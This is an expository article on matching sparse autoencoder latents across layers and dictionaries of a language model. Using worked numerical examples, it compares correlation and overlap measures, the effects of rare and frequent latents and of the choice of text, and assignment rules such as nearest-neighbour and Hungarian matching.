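# Matching sparse autoencoder latents across layers and dictionaries by activation correlation

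## What sparse autoencoder latents are and why they need matching

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can interpret. Each latent stays at zero on most text and becomes active, or "fires", on something fairly specific, such as legal language or the names of animals.

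Matching means working out which latent in one autoencoder corresponds to which latent in another. It is necessary because a thorough study of a model needs many autoencoders, often one for every layer, and separate training runs number their latents in unrelated ways, so latent 512 at layer 6 has no particular relation to latent 512 at layer 7. One method is to run the same text through both autoencoders and pair the latents that fire on the same words with similar strength. Another compares the learned weights directly and needs no text.

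### How a transformer carries information forward

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens.

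Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term "residual stream" for the resulting running sum. After layer $\ell$ the stream at one position is

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} + \dots + u^{(\ell)},$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original token vector and $u^{(k)}$ is everything layer $k$ added. The stream does no processing of its own, and all communication between layers goes through it. Suppose an early layer adds a vector that marks the text as French. That vector stays in the sum, available to every later layer, unless one of them adds its negative and cancels it.

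This persistence is the main reason to expect latents in neighbouring layers to correspond. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders trained separately on each layer can each learn the same persistent direction.

### The sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons in a network are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well if few of the properties are present at once. Undoing superposition requires decomposing the activation vector into more directions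 than it has dimensions, with only a few in use on any token.

A sparse autoencoder learns such a decomposition. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ of length $n$ into a longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

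Written out latent by latent, the decoder step is

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

The number $f_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on this token. Its decoder direction $d_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and keeps most of the $f_j(x)$ at zero, which makes the autoencoder sparse. For example, the autoencoder might reconstruct a vector of 768 numbers as a weighted sum of 64 of its 12,288 decoder directions. Many implementations fix every decoder direction at length one, so the activation alone determines how strongly a latent contributes.

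The function $\sigma$ determines which latents fire. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty on the total activation during training keeps most latents at zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. The choice can affect matching because, under TopK, a latent can be inactive just because $K$ others had larger values on the same token, so its firing pattern depends partly on the rest of the dictionary.

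"Dictionary" here means the full set of latents of one trained autoencoder, although some papers, such as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), use the word for the decoder. The dictionary width is the number of latents, $M$, which researchers choose before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and the widths in *Gemma Scope* range from about 16,000 to about a million. Shi and colleagues distinguish this chosen width from the number of properties the model represents, which is unknown. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents across its main set of over 400 autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues note that many of these latents probably overlap.

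### Latents and features

Bricken and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "feature" both for a unit of the autoencoder and for whatever that unit is supposed to pick out in the model. Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the learned unit to keep the two apart, and this distinction is essential to any discussion of matching.

Anyone with the trained autoencoder can inspect its latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a latent as an activation function, which gives a value on every input, paired with a decoder direction. A feature, by contrast, is a property of the model's own representation. A latent may capture a feature well, capture only part of it, blend two features, or capture nothing the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that no objective based on reconstruction alone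 can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data, and the dictionary may well give the pair a single latent.

So facts about latents are at best indirect evidence about features. If a latent at layer 6 has no counterpart in the layer 7 dictionary, the model may have stopped representing the feature that latent tracked, or it may represent the feature exactly as before while the layer 7 autoencoder uses its latents for other things.

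### Why latent numbers do not carry over

The position of a latent in its dictionary means nothing, and a short calculation shows why. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, that is, a matrix which only reorders the entries of a list. Replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$, and let any JumpReLU thresholds move along with their latents. The activations become $Pf(x)$, the same numbers in a new order, and the reconstruction is

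$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}P f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

exactly what it was. Reconstruction error and sparsity are also unchanged, so training has no reason to favour one order over another. A dictionary of $M$ latents has $M!$ equally good orderings, and the random starting weights largely settle which of them comes out.

Four kinds of comparison run into this problem:

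- **Layers.** Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, describe the result as latents that lack any "vertical" connection, and set out to supply one.
- **Widths.** Two dictionaries of different sizes can describe the same activations at the same layer. One list is then longer than the other, and some latents in it may have no equal in the shorter one.
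- **Random seeds.** A seed fixes the random starting weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three seeds per setting and holds the training data, its order and all other settings constant, which leaves the starting weights as the only source of difference.
- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one moment in its training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints and linked their latents afterwards by activation correlation.

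When two dictionaries differ only in width or random seed, they receive the same activation vectors, so every difference between them comes from the autoencoders. When they come from different layers or model checkpoints, the activation vectors also differ, so a latent could lack a counterpart because of either the model or the autoencoder.

Training one dictionary jointly across layers or checkpoints avoids the need for matching. A crosscoder, which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, has latents that read from and write to several layers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does something similar across training checkpoints, because dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint don't number their latents consistently. Its joint dictionaries keep the numbering consistent but need extra parameters for a separate encoder and decoder at every checkpoint. Neither approach helps with the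 many dictionaries that researchers have already trained independently.

### The same tokens as a common yardstick

To compare latents, researchers run the model on a fixed sample of text with $T$ token positions and record the activation of every latent at every position. Each latent then has a list of $T$ numbers, and entry $t$ refers to the same token in the same context whichever dictionary the latent belongs to. The correlation between two lists is close to 1 when the latents rise and fall together and close to 0 when they have no linear relation. For their samples, Stecher and colleagues used 20,000 token positions and Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens.

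Activation correlation is useful because it does not depend on how either layer encodes its information. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Let $R$ be such a rotation. The activation $x$ becomes $Rx$, and an autoencoder adjusted to fit has encoder $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$ and decoder directions $Rd_j$. Since $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}Rx = W_{\text{enc}}x$, every latent fires exactly as before, but the angle between its decoder direction and a direction in some unrotated space has changed.

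This matters less within a single residual stream, where all layers add to the same vector and so share one set of axes, which makes comparing decoder directions at least meaningful. But the inner neurons of an MLP have their own axes, as does any separately trained model, and if one space has 768 dimensions and the other 1,024, the angle between their directions is undefined. Activation correlation is well defined in all of these cases.

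Matching by activation correlation depends on the sample of text. A latent that never fires on that text has only zero activations, so it cannot be matched. Two latents can also fire on the same tokens because they respond to different properties of text that tend to occur together.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were pairing units by their responses to shared inputs before sparse autoencoders were used on language models. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this with the ordinary units of image networks. They trained four networks of the same design, a variant of AlexNet, on ImageNet photographs, each from a different random initialisation. The four reached nearly the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%), and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same internal units.

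The order of units within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of latents in a dictionary, so they first had to match units between networks. They recorded every unit's activations over the ImageNet validation set and correlated each unit in one network with each unit at the same layer in another. Correlation was suitable because it ignores scale. A unit whose values are all twice as large as another's still correlates perfectly with it.

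They then paired the units in two ways. The first, which they call semi-matching, gives each unit in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, even if another unit already has that partner. The second, one-to-one matching, gives every unit its own partner and maximises the total correlation. The two methods agreed for many units. In the first layer, semi-matching produced correlations from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that some units are learned reliably and others only by particular networks. When they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear dependence, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

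Where the two procedures disagreed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that this can happen when, for example, one network uses six units to cover the variety of human faces and the other uses five. Five of the six may be paired sensibly, but the sixth must then be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also divide up the same material differently. In one form of this, called splitting, a latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent in a small dictionary that is replaced in a larger one by separate latents for "algebra", "geometry" and so on. None of the narrow latents fires everywhere the broad one did, so each correlates with it only in part. A one-to-one matching can link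 "math" to just one of them and must leave the others unpaired or match them poorly.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire in certain cases because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the autoencoder can fold the "starts with S" direction into the decoder direction of the "short" latent, so that this latent alone represents both features. The general latent still fires on other S-words, so it looks correct to anyone who inspects its strongest examples.

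Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting where they knew the true features. They placed four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents on sums of these features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features.

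The sparsity penalty explains why. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which a general feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with a specific one with probability $p_{11}$, always at strength 1. Let $\delta$ run from 0, where each latent keeps to its own feature, to 1, where absorption is complete. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the expected L1 penalty is

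$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as absorption increases. The derivation lets decoder directions grow in length. If they must keep length one, the absorbing latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, when both features are present, and that is still cheaper than two latents at 1 each. The calculation covers one family of solutions and does not prove that the best possible dictionary always absorbs.

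Matching becomes harder when two dictionaries absorb different words. If one "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" and its counterpart does not activate on some other word, both gaps lower their correlation below 1. With a strict enough threshold, a researcher would record the latent as having no counterpart, even though the model's representation of first letters has not changed.

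## Measuring how strongly two latents' activations correlate

Measures differ in how much they lower the score when only one of the two latents fires. Some use how strongly each latent fires, while others use only whether it fires. A measure can also either treat the two latents alike or score how well one predicts the other.

A made-up example shows the differences. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, latent $u$ fires on 100. Latent $v$, at the next layer, fires on 40 of those 100 and nowhere else. Each has the value 1 whenever it fires. Latent $u$ could be a latent for the word "evidence" in any context, and $v$ a latent for evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues found roughly this relation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. A short online summary of their work, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes a layer 2 latent for "evidence" in many contexts,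 followed by later latents that each cover a separate context.

### Measures that use the strength of firing

Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the activations of $u$ and $v$ at token $t$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their averages over all $T$ tokens. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The denominator makes the score independent of the activations' scale. Here $\bar a = 0.01$ and $\bar b = 0.004$, so the numerator is $40 - 0.4 = 39.6$, the two sums in the denominator are 99 and 39.84, and $r$ is about 0.63.

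*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) correlates latent activations between different language models and keeps every position where one or both activations are zero. It keeps them because a latent firing in one model but not the other is a real disagreement, which dropping those positions would hide. In the example, most of the 10,000 tokens have zeros for both latents. Keeping only the tokens where both latents fire would leave 40 tokens with the value 1 on both sides and remove the 60 tokens on which the latents disagree.

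Pearson correlation gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. Suppose $u$ fires at 6 on the 40 shared tokens and at 1 on the other 60. The two latents still fire on the same tokens, but $r$ rises from 0.63 to 0.98. Pearson correlation also measures only linear relations, and mutual exclusion barely affects it. If $v$'s 40 tokens all lay outside $u$'s 100, $r$ would be about −0.006, close to the 0 expected for unrelated latents.

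The uncentred version leaves out the averages:

$$c = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \, \sum_t b_t^2}}.$$

If each latent's record is a vector with $T$ entries, $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two records. It runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative. In the example it is $40/\sqrt{100 \times 40}$, again about 0.63. The two versions nearly agree because rare latents have averages close to zero. Balcells and colleagues also considered an uncentred measure, but warn against calling it "cosine similarity" because that term is also used for the angle between decoder directions.

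Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation similarity with $c$ and calculate its value for a clean split, in which narrower latents divide up a broad latent's tokens and keep its activation values. The score between the broad latent and a narrower one is then the square root of the narrower latent's share of the broad latent's summed squared activation. Latent $v$ has 40% of $u$'s total, which gives $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. If five narrower latents had equal shares, each would score only 0.45, even if together they reproduced the broad latent perfectly.

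Spearman correlation replaces every activation by its rank in the latent's own list, with tied values sharing their average rank, and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks:

$$r_s = r\big(\text{rank}(a),\, \text{rank}(b)\big).$$

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria et al., 2026) uses rank correlation to compare latents in an image model because it is robust to any rescaling that preserves the order of the activations. But rank correlation ignores how far apart the activations are.

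For sparse latents, this makes Spearman depend almost entirely on which tokens the latents fire on, rather than how strongly they fire. In the original example, Spearman and Pearson are both 0.63 because each latent takes only two values. When $u$ fires at 6 on the shared tokens, Pearson rises to 0.98 but Spearman stays at 0.63. The 9,900 tokens on which $u$ is silent share an average rank of 4,950.5, the firings at 1 have rank 9,930.5, and the firings at 6 have rank 9,980.5. A strong activation is therefore only 50 ranks above a weak one, while a weak activation is 4,980 ranks above silence.

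### Measures that use only whether a latent fires

The other measures start by turning each activation into a yes or a no. Let $A$ be the set of tokens on which $u$ fires and $B$ the set on which $v$ fires. Three of the four measures that Balcells and colleagues computed are of this kind (the fourth is Pearson):

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

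Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is active. In the example it is 40/100, or 0.4. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applies it to firing records of 10 million entries to pair latents of Mamba, a language model without attention, with latents of the transformer Pythia. Jaccard penalises $u$ firing without $v$ and $v$ firing without $u$ equally, so the score alone can't show which of them occurred.

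Necessity and sufficiency separate the two. Necessity is how often the upstream (earlier-layer) latent fired when the downstream one did. For $u$ and $v$, it is 40/40, or 1.0. Sufficiency is how often the downstream latent fired when the upstream one did, here 40/100, or 0.4. Together they show that $v$ fires on a subset of $u$'s tokens. A necessity of 1.0 does not make two latents equivalent, because necessity excludes tokens where only the upstream latent fires, of which there are 60 here. Sufficiency excludes any tokens where only the downstream latent fires. Both measures are conditional frequencies and do not establish causation, despite their names.

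The symmetric scores follow from these two. Writing $N$ for necessity and $S$ for sufficiency,

$$\frac{1}{\text{Jaccard}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{S} - 1,$$

and when all activations are 0 or 1 the uncentred correlation is $\sqrt{N S}$. A Jaccard of 0.4 could therefore come from a narrow latent nested inside a broad one, as here, or from two equally broad latents that each fire on about 57% of the other's tokens. The second pair has no general and specific member at all.

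Balcells and colleagues also compared the measures by hand. For each measure, they looked for downstream latents with exactly two high-scoring upstream neighbours and judged whether the descriptions of all three latents made sense together. Necessity and sufficiency gave clearer connections than Pearson or Jaccard. However, the comparison had no numerical score, and it tested how easily the links can be read as implications, which favours necessity and sufficiency because they are directional.

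For yes-or-no data there is also the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of the two records after they have become zeros and ones. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both latents fire, $m_{00}$ the number on which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers on which only $u$ or only $v$ does. Then

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}.$$

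With counts of 40, 9,900, 60 and 0, $\phi$ is 0.63. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared $\phi$ with four other measures on a single dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B. They used each measure to group latents that tend to fire in the same stretch of text, and the groups based on $\phi$ agreed best with the geometry of the decoder directions. This supports using $\phi$ to find families of related latents, but finding the same latent in two dictionaries is a different task.

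The simple matching coefficient, $(m_{11}+m_{00})/T$, is the share of tokens on which two latents agree, including those on which neither fires. Counting those tokens makes almost any two rare latents look alike. The coefficient is 0.994 for $u$ and $v$, and would still be 0.986 if they never fired together. The overlap coefficient, $|A \cap B|/\min(|A|,|B|)$, is 1.0 whenever one latent fires only on tokens where the other also fires, as is the case for $u$ and $v$. The Dice score, $2|A \cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, is 0.57 for $u$ and $v$ and always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

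### Six billion pairs in GPT-2 small

These scores are easy to compute for one pair of latents, but a whole model has too many pairs to process one at a time. Balcells and colleagues used 12 existing dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream as it enters each layer, with 24,576 latents in each. They compared every latent with every latent in the next layer's dictionary, which makes $11 \times 24{,}576^2$ pairs, or more than 6 billion. They used 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. These tokens produce about 3 trillion latent activations, too many to store and correlate afterwards.

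Pearson doesn't require the full records, however. Expanding the formula gives

$$r = \frac{T\sum a_t b_t - \sum a_t \sum b_t}{\sqrt{\big(T\sum a_t^2 - (\sum a_t)^2\big)\big(T\sum b_t^2 - (\sum b_t)^2\big)}},$$

which contains only the number of tokens and five sums. For a given pair of layers, Balcells and colleagues ran a batch of 32 sequences of 128 tokens, or 4,096 tokens, through the model, added the batch's contribution to the running sums, and went on to the next batch. For $u$ and $v$ the final sums would be 100, 40, 100, 40 and 40, whatever the order of the batches. The sums of products for all pairs of latents between two layers fill a table of 24,576 by 24,576 entries, and each batch updates the whole table through one matrix multiplication.

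Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency work the same way, with counts in place of sums. For these three, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as active when its activation reached at least 20% of its maximum over 17.5 million tokens. The finished scores took up about 100 gigabytes. The team then set all scores below 0.1 to zero, because scores that low were unlikely to describe a real connection.

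Two checks guided the choice of 10 million tokens. The first was to count the pairs that almost never fire together (on 10 tokens or fewer) in samples of 500,000 to 20 million tokens. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fell into this group at 2 million tokens and 86% at 10 million. High percentages are partly to be expected, because most pairs of latents are unrelated. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand would both fire on about 10 tokens out of 10 million by chance.

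In the second check, they repeated the Pearson computation on 100 million tokens. The sets of pairs without a score, which had never fired together, overlapped by 97.7% between the two runs, and the scores differed by only 0.00019 on average. This is good evidence that the scores as a whole had stabilized, but weaker evidence about the pairs that matter for matching. Nearly all the scores are close to zero in both runs, so the scores of a few thousand strongly correlated pairs of rare latents could change noticeably with little effect on the average.

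### Why rare latents give unreliable scores

If a latent fires on only 10 of 10 million tokens, almost all the information about its correlation with another latent comes from those 10, so the estimate can be imprecise despite the large sample. To see the effect in a smaller version of the example, take a sample of 500 tokens, in which we expect $u$ to fire 5 times and $v$ twice. If each firing of $u$ independently has a 40% chance of coinciding with $v$, the sample contains exactly two shared firings only about 35% of the time. With one shared firing, $r$ is 0.45; with three, it is 0.77; and with four, 0.89. About 8% of the time, $v$ does not fire at all, and the correlation is undefined because the denominator is zero.

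The standard error of an estimated co-firing rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of firings. Suppose $v$ truly fires on 90% of the tokens where $u$ fires. Estimating that rate from 10 firings of $u$ gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, and 1,000 firings reduce it to about 1 point. Ten firings are therefore too few for a strict test such as the Pearson threshold of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues chose for matches. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about 10 shared firings may be spurious.

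Repeated text adds to the problem, because ten firings on ten copies of the same copyright notice are closer to one observation than to ten. Any two latents that respond to something in that notice can appear to match perfectly. For this reason, Suvorikova and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens. But in a simulation where rare documents strongly affected the estimates, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

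The usual remedy is to exclude latents that fire too rarely, but the thresholds vary widely. Stecher and colleagues require at least 100 firings in 20,000 token positions, or 0.5%. Ognev and colleagues require 10 firings in a sample of 300,000. The stricter rule gives more stable correlations but removes many narrow latents. It would exclude latent $v$, which fires on 0.4% of tokens, so a study using that rule would report nothing about evidence in court.

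Low scores for rare latents can reflect real differences between models as well as noise. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary that four language models share, so they could correlate each latent's activations in one model with its activations in another. Of 27,439 latents, 925 had correlations near zero. These fired a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for latents with correlations above 0.5. Seventy-six firings should usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.8, so some of these rare latents probably behave differently from model to model.

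### Very frequent latents

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens cause the opposite problem, because they coincide with almost everything. If $u$ fires on 90% of tokens, independently of $v$, its necessity for $v$ is still about 0.9. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.33 and, with activations of 0 and 1, an uncentred correlation of 0.5. Their expected Pearson correlation is 0, because subtracting the averages removes the agreement produced by firing rates alone. This is the main practical reason to prefer Pearson to the uncentred version when a dictionary contains latents that fire often.

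With the directional measures, one can correct for frequency separately. Stecher and colleagues link a broad latent to a narrower one at a later layer only if the broad one fires on enough of the narrow one's tokens, which is the same quantity as necessity, and if the pair also has a "lift" above 2. Lift is the number of shared firings divided by the number expected by chance:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{T\,|A \cap B|}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

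For $u$ and $v$ it is 100. A latent that fires on more than half of all tokens cannot reach 2, however closely its activations track another latent's, so this check excludes the most frequent latents.

A random baseline is another option. Ognev and colleagues shuffled latents among others that fire about equally often and recomputed the correlations 100 times, which gave a chance level of about 0. Matching the frequencies matters because a baseline that mixes rare and common latents would be too low for some pairs and too high for others.

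A difference in firing frequency limits the score, even with a perfect correction for chance. If one latent fires on 1% of tokens and another on 0.4%, and all activations are 0 or 1, their Pearson correlation cannot exceed 0.63 and their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed 0.4. Latents $u$ and $v$ already reach these limits.

### What counts as firing

Jaccard, necessity, sufficiency and phi all depend on the threshold above which a latent counts as firing. In the earlier example where $u$ fires at 6 on the shared tokens and at 1 on the others, Jaccard is 0.4 if any activation above zero counts. If the threshold is 20% of the maximum, $u$ must reach 1.2, so its 60 weaker firings no longer count and Jaccard rises to 1.0. The higher figure may be more sensible if the weak activations are noise, but it would hide a real difference if they are not.

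Balcells and colleagues chose a relative threshold because maximum activations vary widely between latents. A fixed threshold might be higher than every activation of one latent and lower than nearly all activations of another. But a maximum depends on a single token, so one unusually strong activation of 6 would put all of $u$'s ordinary activations of 1 below the relative threshold.

Other studies draw the line elsewhere:

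- Li, Michaud and colleagues count activations above 1 and treat two latents as co-occurring if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. This picks up shared topics but would also join latents that never fire on the same word.
- *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how common latents are with one threshold per dictionary, the median of all positive activations. A latent that only ever fires weakly then hardly counts as firing at all.
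- *MetaSAEs* (2026) deals with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Whether a latent fires on one token then depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. The remedy is a fixed threshold for each latent, calibrated on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as before.

Pearson correlation on the raw activations needs no such threshold, but the BatchTopK problem also affects it because the autoencoder's activation function determines which values are zero.

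### The choice of text

A latent's firing rate depends on the text used to measure it. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes one latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires at more than 50 of 511 positions in one sequence and at none in another. Similarity scores therefore depend on the text too. If the 10,000 tokens came mostly from court records, $u$ might fire on 50 tokens, 40 of them shared with $v$. Jaccard would double to 0.8 and Pearson would rise to 0.89, although the model and both dictionaries would be unchanged. Adding text on which neither latent fires has much less effect. Another 10,000 such tokens added to the original sample would leave Jaccard at 0.4 and Pearson at 0.63.

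Mixing different kinds of text can also create a correlation. Suppose a sample is half code and half prose, and two latents each fire independently on a random half of the code tokens and never on prose. Their correlation is 0 within the code but 0.33 over the whole sample, because neither fires on the prose.

Latents are often matched on different text from what their autoencoders were trained on. For example, the GPT-2 small dictionaries were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, according to their model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, but Balcells and colleagues measured correlations on the Pile, which also contains code and scientific papers. More varied text activates more latents, but some of them may respond to unfamiliar material in ways that training never shaped. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same trained dictionaries on different topics and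 treat the choice of text as part of the definition of similarity, so a score has a clear meaning only when the text used to compute it is specified.

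## Turning similarity scores into matches

Two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small have about 600 million similarity scores between their latents. To turn these scores into matches, researchers need a rule for choosing partners and usually a threshold that even the best partner must reach. Using different rules or thresholds on the same scores can lead them to very different conclusions about which latents persist.

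### Rules for choosing partners

Suppose two small dictionaries contain latents A1 and A2, and B1 and B2, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

B1 is the best partner for both A1 and A2, which is where the rules start to disagree.

Nearest-neighbour matching, the "semi-matching" of Li and colleagues, links both A1 and A2 to B1. The outcome depends on the direction. Starting from the second dictionary, B1 and B2 both link to A1. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses this rule to compare latents of the transformer Pythia with latents of Mamba, and writes the direction into the score:

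$$\rho_i^{p \to m} = \max_j \, r(i, j),$$

where $i$ is a Pythia latent and $j$ runs over all 24,576 latents in a Mamba dictionary. A high average shows that Pythia's latents have counterparts in Mamba. It leaves open whether Mamba has many further latents with no counterpart in Pythia.

Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's highest-scoring partner. Only A1–B1 qualifies here, so A2 stays unmatched despite its score of 0.85. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies this rule to individual neurons in pairs of models. Top-$k$ matching is looser and keeps each latent's $k$ best partners. With $k=2$ it would keep all four pairs in this example, including the one at 0.10, so it also needs a score threshold.

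One-to-one matching allows each latent at most one partner. The simplest method, used in *Semantic Convergence* (2025), is greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pair of unmatched latents. In the example, it matches A1–B1 (0.90) and then A2–B2 (0.10), for a total of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the assignment with the highest total. It matches A1–B2 (0.80) and A2–B1 (0.85), for a total of 1.65, which leaves out A1–B1, the highest-scoring pair in the table.

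A small adjustment to the table shows why no assignment can beat 1.65. Subtract 0.30 from both scores in column B1:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Every one-to-one assignment uses B1 exactly once, so every total falls by 0.30 and the ranking of assignments stays the same. The highest scores in the two rows are now in different columns, so taking both gives the highest possible total. The Hungarian algorithm finds adjustments of this kind for tables of any size. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of latents, which is slow for wide dictionaries but far faster than trying all $M!$ assignments.

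Maximizing the total helps if B1, A2's only good partner, really is its counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm then uses A2's lack of other good partners to correct a misleading 0.90. But if the second dictionary has no counterpart for A2, the algorithm moves A1 away from its true partner to make room for A2.

Such conflicts may be uncommon among strong matches. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares dictionaries from different random seeds by their decoder directions, and finds that nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching select almost the same set of latents, with an intersection over union of 0.978. This is reassuring for dictionaries of equal width at one layer, but less so when one dictionary splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent.

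A one-to-one assignment between dictionaries of equal width also gives every latent a partner, even if none is a good match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the similarities of the assigned pairs have two separate peaks, one for close counterparts and one for "orphans", which are nearly unrelated to their partners. Agreement between two assignments doesn't rule out orphans. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can select the same partner for a latent even when the latent and its partner are poorly aligned, because each procedure only selects the best option within a complete assignment.

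A threshold removes the orphans, but its effect depends on when the researcher applies it. Applying a threshold of 0.82 after the Hungarian step keeps A2–B1 but leaves A1 unmatched, because its assigned partner scores 0.80, even though the table contains another partner for it at 0.90. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* applies the threshold first. It discards all pairs with a Pearson correlation below 0.7, then looks for the largest possible number of one-to-one matches among the rest. This suits a study of how much two dictionaries share, but it does not favor a pair at 0.99 over a pair at 0.71.

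### Where to put the threshold

Balcells and colleagues chose a Pearson threshold of 0.95 to separate equivalent latents from merely similar ones. They started at 0.5 and used a program that showed the experimenter random pairs of latents with scores near the current threshold, along with short GPT-3.5 descriptions of each latent. The experimenter judged whether the two latents in each pair seemed to mean the same thing. The program then raised or lowered the threshold, as in a binary search, until the remaining range was narrow.

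The published examples show why the threshold is high. In a pair with a similarity of 0.71, one latent responds to the surname "Mul" and the other to terms about the city of Varanasi. At 0.82, one responds to long number sequences and the other to phone numbers. Even at 0.976, one latent is described as "proper nouns of people's names" and the other as the name "Don".

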